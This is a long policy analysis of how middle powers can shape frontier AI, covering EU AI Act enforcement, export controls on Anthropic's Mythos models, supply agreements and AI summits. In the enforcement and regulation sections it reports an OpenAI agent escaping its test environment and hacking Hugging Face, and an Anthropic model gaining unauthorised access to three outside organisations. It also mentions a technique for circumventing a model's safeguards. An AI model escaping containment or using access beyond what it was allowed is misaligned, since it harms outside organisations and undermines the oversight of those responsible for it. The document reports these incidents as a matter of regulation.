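According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance some other way.

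Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. A developer may use the Code to show that it meets its duties, but only an official European standard would create a legal presumption that it does. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose AI models. The EU has also repealed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. As Schwab and colleagues conclude, the most detailed rules on models in any of the jurisdictions they studied bind only the companies that accepted them.

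### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose AI began in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

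The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI developers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and how they monitor use after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The duty to publish that summary had applied for a year, so voluntary compliance had been patchy.

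The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

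On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not opened a formal case or imposed a penalty.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

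The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route: treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

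The answer determines how early the EU has authority over a model. If the lawyers are right, the EU must wait until a company offers the model for sale. On the Commission's reading, a developer would also have to consider European law when designing an internal test, at least if a failure could have effects outside the company. If Bloomberg's sources are right, a developer could even breach the Act through a careless assessment.

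### What developers have done differently

The clearest changes so far concern what companies show officials. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a Commission spokesperson's warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, according to Stan, and Agence Europe reports that the company offered ENISA access.

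The timing suggests that the approaching powers helped bring about the concession, though OpenAI's example may have put just as much pressure on Anthropic. The concession let European officials look at the model but didn't change it. The requests for information have produced documents. None of these episodes shows that a developer trained a model differently, strengthened a safeguard or delayed a release because of the Act.

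### The dispute over the Brussels effect

People outside Europe benefit from the Act only if developers also apply its requirements elsewhere. In what is called the *Brussels effect*, EU rules spread beyond the EU because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which required companies to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data. They then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system running for everyone else.

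Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that AI rules will spread in this way, because a developer can sell the same trained model in every market and vary the paperwork. It can give European customers a full set of risk assessments and customers elsewhere the legal minimum. This costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might eventually require changes to the model itself if it specifies them early enough.

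Iradukunda (2025), in the same summary, argues the opposite, that the Code of Practice becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. The Code's safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products built from it, and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

In both arguments, a rule has effects outside Europe when it forces a change to the model. They differ on how many duties force such a change and how expensive it would be to confine the change to Europe, which varies by duty. Security can't be confined to Europe, because a thief who copies the weights from a server in California has the same model that Europeans use. Testing is also hard to confine, because a developer that finds a flaw while preparing for the European market also knows about it when selling the model elsewhere, even if it isn't obliged to repair it there. Using further training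 to change how the model behaves only in Europe would produce a second model, which the company would have to test and maintain.

Filters and identity checks around a closed model are much easier to vary. Anthropic already varies them by customer with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and could presumably vary them by country. Iradukunda's claim therefore looks strong for security and testing but too broad for safeguards. Christoph is right about most documents except the training summary, which anyone in the world can read once the developer publishes it.

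Neither argument is backed by data on what developers did. Measuring the Code's effect would be difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks before it existed, and California now has a law on frontier models too. A signatory that tests its models the same way in every country may be following the Code, California's law or its own policy.

### Products that companies kept out of Europe

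A developer can also respond to a European rule by delaying or withholding a product. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. In 2024 Meta didn't license the Llama 3.2 models that process images as well as text to companies and individuals based in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

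These cases show that large companies will temporarily leave part of the European market unserved. They are poor evidence of how companies would respond to the AI Act's safety duties, because those duties did not yet apply and the disputes were mainly about personal data. But even a short delay matters for frontier models, which now seldom lead for much more than three months. A delay like Bard's would leave Europeans without the best model for most of that time.

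### Binding law in twenty jurisdictions

Other countries could join the EU in setting conditions, but few have the laws they would need. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each relevant provision in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions (including monitoring for breaches), and serious incident reporting. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing in an area, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

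The search found 101 instruments with 382 provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow for assessment by an independent party.

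South Korea is at least a partial exception to the paper's headline result that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The paper's detailed findings also include Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding duty that reaches the company that built the model. However, South Korea's rules for the most advanced models are narrow. They cover only models at or above $10^{26}$ operations that are also state of the art and pass a test of severity. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 would be presumed to carry systemic risk under EU rules but would fall outside South Korea's class of most advanced models.

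The sample isn't random, and the four areas come partly from EU law, so any comparison favours the EU. The mapping also covers what the texts require rather than what companies do. Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Foreign developers may not read it that way.

### LaForge and Orr's proposal

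In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers combine their markets and admit only models that meet common safety requirements, including compulsory testing before deployment and independent audits. They named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes their commentary. They acknowledged that agreement will be difficult but cited nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents.

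Pooling markets helps countries set conditions for selling AI models only if they accept each other's audits. If India and Brazil each insisted on its own audit, models would need separate testing for each market.

Each participant would need a law that identifies the models covered, forbids their sale until they have passed, and empowers an authority to keep them out. Schwab and colleagues' findings give a rough idea of how far each one has to go:

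| Participant | Binding rules now | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers must test models with systemic risk, but may do it themselves | Compulsory independent audits, with results due before release |
| South Korea | Risk and assessment duties, with a high threshold for advanced models | A threshold shared with the others, audits, and a bar on untested models |
| Japan | None on general-purpose AI; testing requirements for suppliers to the government | Its first binding duties on developers |
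| India | One instrument, which concerns online intermediaries | A law on models, to replace voluntary guidelines |
| Brazil | Rules on crimes, courts and elections | Its general AI bill, in committee for over three years, with outside testing included |
| South Africa | None; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 | Everything |

Agreeing on what counts as passing a test may be harder than getting the bills enacted. Most of the provisions Schwab and colleagues found specify a kind of test but no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure. That vagueness is workable in a voluntary guideline, but a customs-style barrier needs a defined standard, because a company turned away would immediately ask which threshold it had missed.

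LaForge and Orr want a coordinated agenda in place for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. New statutes are unlikely by then. Chile's bill, which would also bind developers, has been before its legislature since 2024. Academics, businesses and civil society groups all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings.

Governments can start faster by setting conditions on their own purchases. Japan's 2026 guideline requires government suppliers to complete checks before release and again after a major update to the model. Several governments could adopt the same list of checks without waiting for their parliaments, although suppliers that refused would risk losing only those governments' contracts.

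### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this whole approach should be abandoned. He concedes that the safety chapter of the Code is an effective way to implement the Act. But he expects the EU to back down once a requirement starts to burden a frontier developer, because the developer can call on the US administration and use its own economic weight. That would leave mostly transparency, and he questions whether Europe gets much more of it than California's law already provides.

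He also thinks the opportunity to use a consumer market to influence foreign AI companies has passed. This approach works best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details before politicians take notice, as they could with the GDPR. AI is now a prominent political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that constrain American technology companies.

Leicht also argues that such regulation does harm. American opponents of AI safety can dismiss it as a European import. Advocates who say publicly that they want to constrain the United States from outside make it harder to agree even on treaties that would have constrained it only incidentally. At home, they ask their governments to use scarce leverage for a benefit that goes mainly to the rest of the world, and they lose credibility on matters where they could help. Leicht would rather they worked on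 defences against misuse, the economic damage AI may do to countries without frontier developers, and national AI strategy.

One of his premises supports the Brussels effect. He argues that conditions of sale in a vital market amount to regulation of development, because companies can't feasibly build a wholly separate product for it. On this point he is closer to Iradukunda than to Christoph. The two sceptical arguments are in tension, because if Christoph is right that developers can comply by doing extra paperwork for Europe alone, the Act costs them little and Washington has less reason to retaliate.

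### American trade pressure

There is good evidence of the pressure Leicht describes. According to a study cited by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, ten American technology lobby groups made 260 complaints to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the most frequent targets. However, most of the complaints weren't about AI safety. The most common subject was restrictions on moving data across borders, followed by digital services taxes and the regulation of cloud services.

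President Trump also accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Stan reports that he has threatened tariffs. American criticism grew after the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under a separate digital law. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could escalate the dispute.

American pressure did not cause every retreat, though. The Chilean experts interviewed by Schwab and colleagues blamed the stalled bill on domestic opposition and a new government. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives attributes the failure of Canada's AI bill partly to a consultation dominated by industry.

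### Replies to Leicht

Events since August count somewhat against Leicht's forecast. The AI Office has pressed the two leading American developers about their worst incidents of the year, despite the risk of a trade dispute. But answering questions takes little effort, and the forecast concerns demands that are burdensome to meet. The Commission would properly test the forecast only by ordering a developer to change a model or its testing practice, and then keeping that order in place if Washington objected.

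A second reply is that countries face this pressure because they regulate alone. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that lobbyists exploit differences between national rules and pressure countries one at a time, so joint enforcement is the best defence. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that AI policy specialists meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa also called for a coalition of middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to shape guardrails. A coalition would make it harder to pressure a single member over its own law, but Washington could still threaten all the members at once, as it already does with the EU.

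Leicht's claim that foreign regulation damages the cause of AI safety in the United States is plausible, but he does not measure the damage. Most of these governments already concentrate on how people use AI, as he advises. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. Very little binding regulation of model developers exists outside the EU and South Korea, so other governments have little to abandon.

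## Negotiating a guaranteed supply of frontier models

A condition of sale works only on a developer that wants to sell. During 2026 several governments wanted models that Anthropic was rationing or that the US government had told it to withhold, so they began to negotiate for access.

### Who received Claude Mythos in the spring

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, on condition that they used it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists roughly 50 initial partners. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only partner outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol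 EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Many of the new partners maintain widely used software, and others work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose them by how much harm an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A government therefore didn't need to bargain to get its country's power company chosen, and had no obvious way to bargain for this.

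After weeks of talks with the EU and a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in late May. The two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, according to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*.

### The directive of 12 June

In early June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. Four days later, on 12 June, it received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It shut down both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access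 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A customer could breach such an order without anyone logging in, for example if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

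The government cited national security. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a company CNN identified as Amazon had found what the government said was a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that more than 120 specialists signed an open letter against the directive.

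Whoever was right about the safeguards, foreign customers got no notice and allies got no exemption. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington wanted to stop the model at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without thinking about customers or allies abroad. If so, the allies had little to negotiate about, because nothing they could concede would have addressed the American concern.

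The immediate damage was limited because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, and customers had had only four days to build on Fable 5. A cut-off would do much more harm if it covered several companies' models or came after years of use.

### The G7 summit at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the directive. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised a plan with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. A diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). Trusted partners would have had a standing exemption rather than an exception for one model.

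On 17 June the leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American firms could lose value if access to their models could be cut off suddenly, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He added that France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that European and American financial systems are interconnected. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), she calls safe use of the best models a "mutual interest". Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

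Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the proposal, but the lunch had no binding outcome. The summit also ended without an agreement on access, and Clubic adds that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. Macron's promise to invest at home was the closest thing to a threat, but France would need years to carry it out.

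### How the controls ended

In late June the Commerce Department let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* summarises a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks in Fable.

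The known concession therefore came from the developer, and American organisations were the first to benefit. The allies' protests may have made the ban harder to maintain, but Lutnick said his aims were alignment within the US government and American leadership in AI.

The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it deems this appropriate, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which republishes an Axios report. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners at first. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases.

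### What the EU obtained

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. The two sides had disagreed over the summer about the type and scope of access, and the American restrictions complicated the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then.

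This is the clearest case of a bloc obtaining a restricted model by negotiating, but the deal only let one agency test one version. The parties haven't published their terms, and nothing suggests that European hospitals, banks or ministries gained any assurance of supply. ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, which was already the latest version. The British institute, which had used the original Mythos since April, didn't get it either, according to Bloomberg's source. Past access evidently didn't entitle either of them to the next model.

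The United Arab Emirates probably came closer to a real supply agreement with its Stargate deal. But the June directive barred all foreign nationals, and its wording made no exception for Emiratis. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the United States should include trusted partners in the process so they could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

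### What a supply agreement could contain

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht makes the fullest case for agreements that guarantee supply. He thinks countries will need models close to the best available so that companies can compete with rivals that use better AI, officials can process a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and security services can withstand attackers with near-frontier systems. Ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for this because AI developers are young companies that keep changing their prices and products. Leicht proposes that governments sign framework agreements with developers. A government would buy its own services under the agreement and also secure guarantees for private companies' contracts.

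Leicht calls for layers of protection because the risks differ in severity. The mildest is that a developer raises prices or supplies a weaker model. Buyers can protect themselves by building software that works with several companies' models. A more serious risk is that suppliers divert scarce computing power to training or to customers at home. Some domestic capacity and contracts with data centres in several countries help against this. The worst risk is a complete cut-off, for which he suggests secure national data centres for security work and a weaker allied model, such as Mistral's, as a fallback. Leicht accepts that nothing removes this last risk. A country that ran its whole economy on its own models and computers would go bankrupt before a cut-off happened.

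The table applies the main terms that a supply agreement could contain to the events of 12 June.

| Term | What the buyer would get | Effect on a cut-off like the one in June |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity and notice | The model stays available for a fixed period, such as six months, after the developer announces its withdrawal | None if only the developer signed, because it must obey a US order |
| Computing capacity on home soil | Reserved processors in a local data centre | None alone, because the order barred foreign users everywhere |
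| Government and emergency-defence use | Named agencies keep their access and get priority during a cyberattack | Useful if Washington had agreed to an exemption in advance |
| Audit rights | Inspectors may check the safeguards and confirm which version the developer supplies | Indirect: foreign experts could have judged the alleged flaw themselves |
| Safety terms | The developer tests updates, reports incidents and repairs faults | Indirect: better safeguards would give Washington less reason to intervene |

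A contract with a developer can therefore deal with prices and shortages, but protection from a cut-off requires a promise from the US government. Washington could agree to consult partners before it restricts a model, or license certain agencies in advance. A later administration might break the promise, but doing so openly would be harder than sending a letter to a company that had promised its foreign customers nothing. Leicht considers the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States perhaps the closest existing example, but the deal has stalled.

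Local computing capacity looks like the easiest term to obtain because developers may want it too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht suggests that developers would like to move some capacity abroad to reduce their exposure to American politics and local opposition to data centres. This is practical only if construction is quick, and he considers 18 to 24 months a realistic benchmark for a large site. A country can therefore offer fast permits and grid connections.

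Chatham House puts less weight on contracts. It recommends investing in skilled people and research, while also seeking partnerships with powerful AI companies and investment from them. It doesn't expect middle powers to match American infrastructure. The EU's €20 billion for computing is about 5% of Stargate's planned $500 billion. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) also want these countries to compete at using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. Both approaches would be useful whichever company supplies the model, but neither guarantees a supply, and successful adoption would make a cut-off more harmful.

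### Separate deals and joint purchasing

A government that negotiates alone can move quickly and offer whatever it has, such as cheap electricity or a large public-sector contract. But small countries have less to offer and may have to accept standard terms. A developer short of computing power could also serve its favoured partners first.

Joint purchasing, like a bloc's joint demands, helps most with terms that a developer can meet once for everyone. One team of inspectors can examine the model for all the buyers, and the developer can send every buyer the same incident report. Computing capacity can't be shared in this way, because each additional user needs more processors. Countries would probably do best to negotiate audits and reporting together and arrange computing capacity separately. Leicht also recommends joint negotiations, along with a variety of contracts.

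Joint negotiation could also show whether a more ambitious coalition would last. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj proposes that middle powers pool their bargaining assets to obtain frontier access before they spend hundreds of billions on a model of their own. If the negotiating coalition collapsed, its members would learn before spending that money that they couldn't have managed the larger project.

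### Open-weight models as a fallback

A buyer that can fall back on open-weight models has less to lose if its supply is cut off, so it should offer less for a guarantee. This protection weakens over time, because a downloaded model becomes outdated and its developer may stop releasing new ones. Leicht warns that Chinese companies could stop releasing theirs once other countries depend on them.

In cyber defence, open-weight models also help attackers. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. A bank would then need an equally capable model before attackers had one, so that it could fix its security flaws first. Open-weight models may therefore make guaranteed access less important for office work but more important for security. Early access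 also loses its value quickly. More than three months of Anthropic's forecast period had passed when ENISA received Mythos 5.

Middle powers could pay for an open-weight model of their own that stayed a few months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours put this idea to Leicht, who doubted that the United States would welcome it. American agencies would have about four months to prepare before each new dangerous capability became available to terrorists and hostile states, and American companies would have as long to sell an exclusive product before a free one undercut them.

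### A jointly built frontier model

*The Moonshot* describes what a coalition would need to do if it could not trust any supply agreement. Leicht presents it partly as a plan and partly to show how hard the task would be. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, and expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A coalition that took two years to agree would therefore pay about $900 billion.

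The case for spending so much rests on several assumptions:

- The best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, so models a few months behind aren't good enough.
- The United States is too unpredictable for any supply agreement to bind it.
- No new technique will let a small project catch up cheaply. The coalition must compete on computing power, as the leading companies do.
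- Governments will pay, because capital markets outside the United States are too shallow.

The third assumption makes the cost of the project hard to avoid. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which also favours a partnership, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. Leicht's $500 billion budget comes to $125 billion a year. Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026 alone, much of it for AI infrastructure. The companies also need this equipment to serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but $500 billion could still be too little. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost.

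Leicht thinks the likely founders of the bloc are the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He doubts that the invited countries would reliably join, since they have security and other ties to the United States. Washington could also draw a member away by offering data centres and an exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the outset, so that they would gain little by leaving.

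The June cut-off strengthened the case for building in Europe, but European companies remain divided. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told Europe to "build or surrender", while Max Junestrand of the Swedish legal software company Legora called the attempt "very wishful thinking", according to *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* (2026). Both have a commercial interest in their answers, because Mistral would be an obvious recipient of the money and Legora sells AI tools to law firms. Von der Leyen said in September that Europe need not develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, which suggests the Commission is not about to commit to Leicht's project.

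Mensch's strongest point is that Washington restored access to Fable without consulting Europe, a complaint he made in a column, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. A European model would end this dependence on Washington's decisions only if it could run without American chips or permission to use them.

### The influenza bargain

Countries have bargained for access to foreign companies' products before. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the laboratories of the World Health Organization (WHO). Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave samples for free and companies then used them to develop vaccines those countries couldn't afford. The dispute led to four years of negotiations, and in 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

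Under the framework's contracts, a vaccine manufacturer that wants samples of a potentially pandemic virus must accept at least two obligations from a list. It can, for example, promise to donate at least 10% of its vaccine to the WHO during a pandemic, as doses are produced, or to reserve at least 10% at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network also help pay for it every year.

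Two features kept the bargain in place. Influenza viruses keep changing, so manufacturers need new samples and have a reason to stay in the system. They also sign before a pandemic, when nobody knows who will be short of vaccine.

The comparison fails on the first of these, because no middle power regularly supplies frontier developers with something they can't replace. The nearest equivalents are chip-making machines and memory chips, whose sale Washington can restrict. A country that hosts data centres could still copy the form of the contract by requiring a developer to reserve a tenth of the site's capacity for local use. Once the developer had built the site, it would have less reason to keep its promise, unless it wanted to expand.

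No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the influenza framework is also untested in a real emergency. During the 2009 pandemic, the Australian government made the vaccine manufacturer CSL meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. An AI developer's home government could likewise put domestic needs ahead of a supply contract if it hasn't agreed to the contract.

### The Pan American vaccine fund

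The Pan American Health Organization's Revolving Fund has bought vaccines jointly for countries in the Americas since the late 1970s. Each country estimates its needs for the coming year. The organisation adds up the orders, invites manufacturers to bid and negotiates one price for all members. It can pay the manufacturer from a common fund, which the country then has 60 days to repay. Small countries get the same price as large ones, and manufacturers get predictable orders and prompt payment, so both have reasons to take part every year.

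Frontier models are harder to buy this way because only a few American companies sell the best ones, and they replace them every few months, while several manufacturers can often make the same vaccine to a stable standard. Buyers can also stockpile vaccines, but a closed model stops working when its developer turns it off. The fund's method would suit yearly contracts for ordinary office AI, where several suppliers compete. It would do little about a shortage caused by a government order, like the one in June.

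### Does bargaining for supply weaken safety demands?

A government that badly wants a model may stop asking how safe it is. At Evian the leaders pleaded for access to models that the US government had just restricted on security grounds. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but the public accounts don't show the allies proposing that the alleged flaw be fixed as a condition of access. Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the safeguards between themselves.

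The EU has so far kept negotiations over access to frontier models separate from its regulation of AI companies. In early July, while an EU delegation was in the United States to prepare talks on frontier models and chips, a Commission spokesperson said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". On 6 November, two months after ENISA received Mythos 5, the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI further questions about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

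This shows that access to a model didn't stop the regulator from asking questions, though asking them carried little risk for the EU. The Commission would face a harder choice if it had to order a change to a model while ENISA was asking for the next version. The EU also has an advantage over most countries because its safety duties are in a statute, which officials can't trade away to obtain a model. In a country without such a law, safety terms would have to go into the purchase contract, where negotiators would weigh them against price and capacity. They would be tempted to drop the safety terms first, because a minister can show voters a new data centre more easily than a prevented accident.

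Buyers have a selfish reason to ask for some safety terms. The June interruption began with an alleged weakness in a model's safeguards, so a customer that wants uninterrupted service should care how well the developer tests them and should want to hear about incidents before they lead to a government order. This reasoning applies to faults that might get a model withdrawn, but less so to safeguards that make the product slower or more likely to refuse requests. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and a buyer that could negotiate its own terms might ask the company to loosen them.

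## AI summits and the company commitments they produced

A country can host a summit without owning chips, a large market or an AI company. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the previous summits, and none is a frontier country. Switzerland expects its 2027 summit in Geneva to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Leicht estimates that a jointly built frontier model would cost about $500 billion.

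### What a host controls

The host of an AI summit chooses its subject and guests. Britain devoted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the severe risks of frontier models and invited China over the objections of some politicians in its governing party. The host also writes the first draft of the declaration. Delegations that dislike a sentence must argue for its removal or publicly refuse to sign, so much of the draft usually survives.

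A summit's date works as a deadline because officials and executives don't want to arrive with nothing to announce. Governments can also agree at one summit on promises that fall due at the next. When a company makes a promise publicly, journalists and campaigners can check whether it was kept. The host can also use the summit to found an institution that continues after the meeting ends.

Summit commitments don't force a developer to do anything. In the earlier bargaining example, the developer lost 50 when a country closed its market. Breaking a summit promise causes it some embarrassment, perhaps equivalent to a loss of 5. A host should therefore expect to secure commitments that require little sacrifice, such as writing down a safety policy, but not ones that require a great deal, such as halting a model that rivals are about to match.

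### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit and host | Main text | Who signed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 (United Kingdom) | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | British and American safety institutes; an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 (South Korea and the United Kingdom) | Seoul Declaration, a ministerial statement and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Ten countries and the EU (declaration); 27 countries and the EU (statement); 16 companies (commitments) | Company safety frameworks; a statement of intent that led to the International Network |
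| Paris, February 2025 (France, with India as co-chair) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 (India) | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | Voluntary company commitments on usage data and on testing in more languages |

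The Bletchley Declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says the declaration firmly established safety as a top concern of AI policy. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to tests before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

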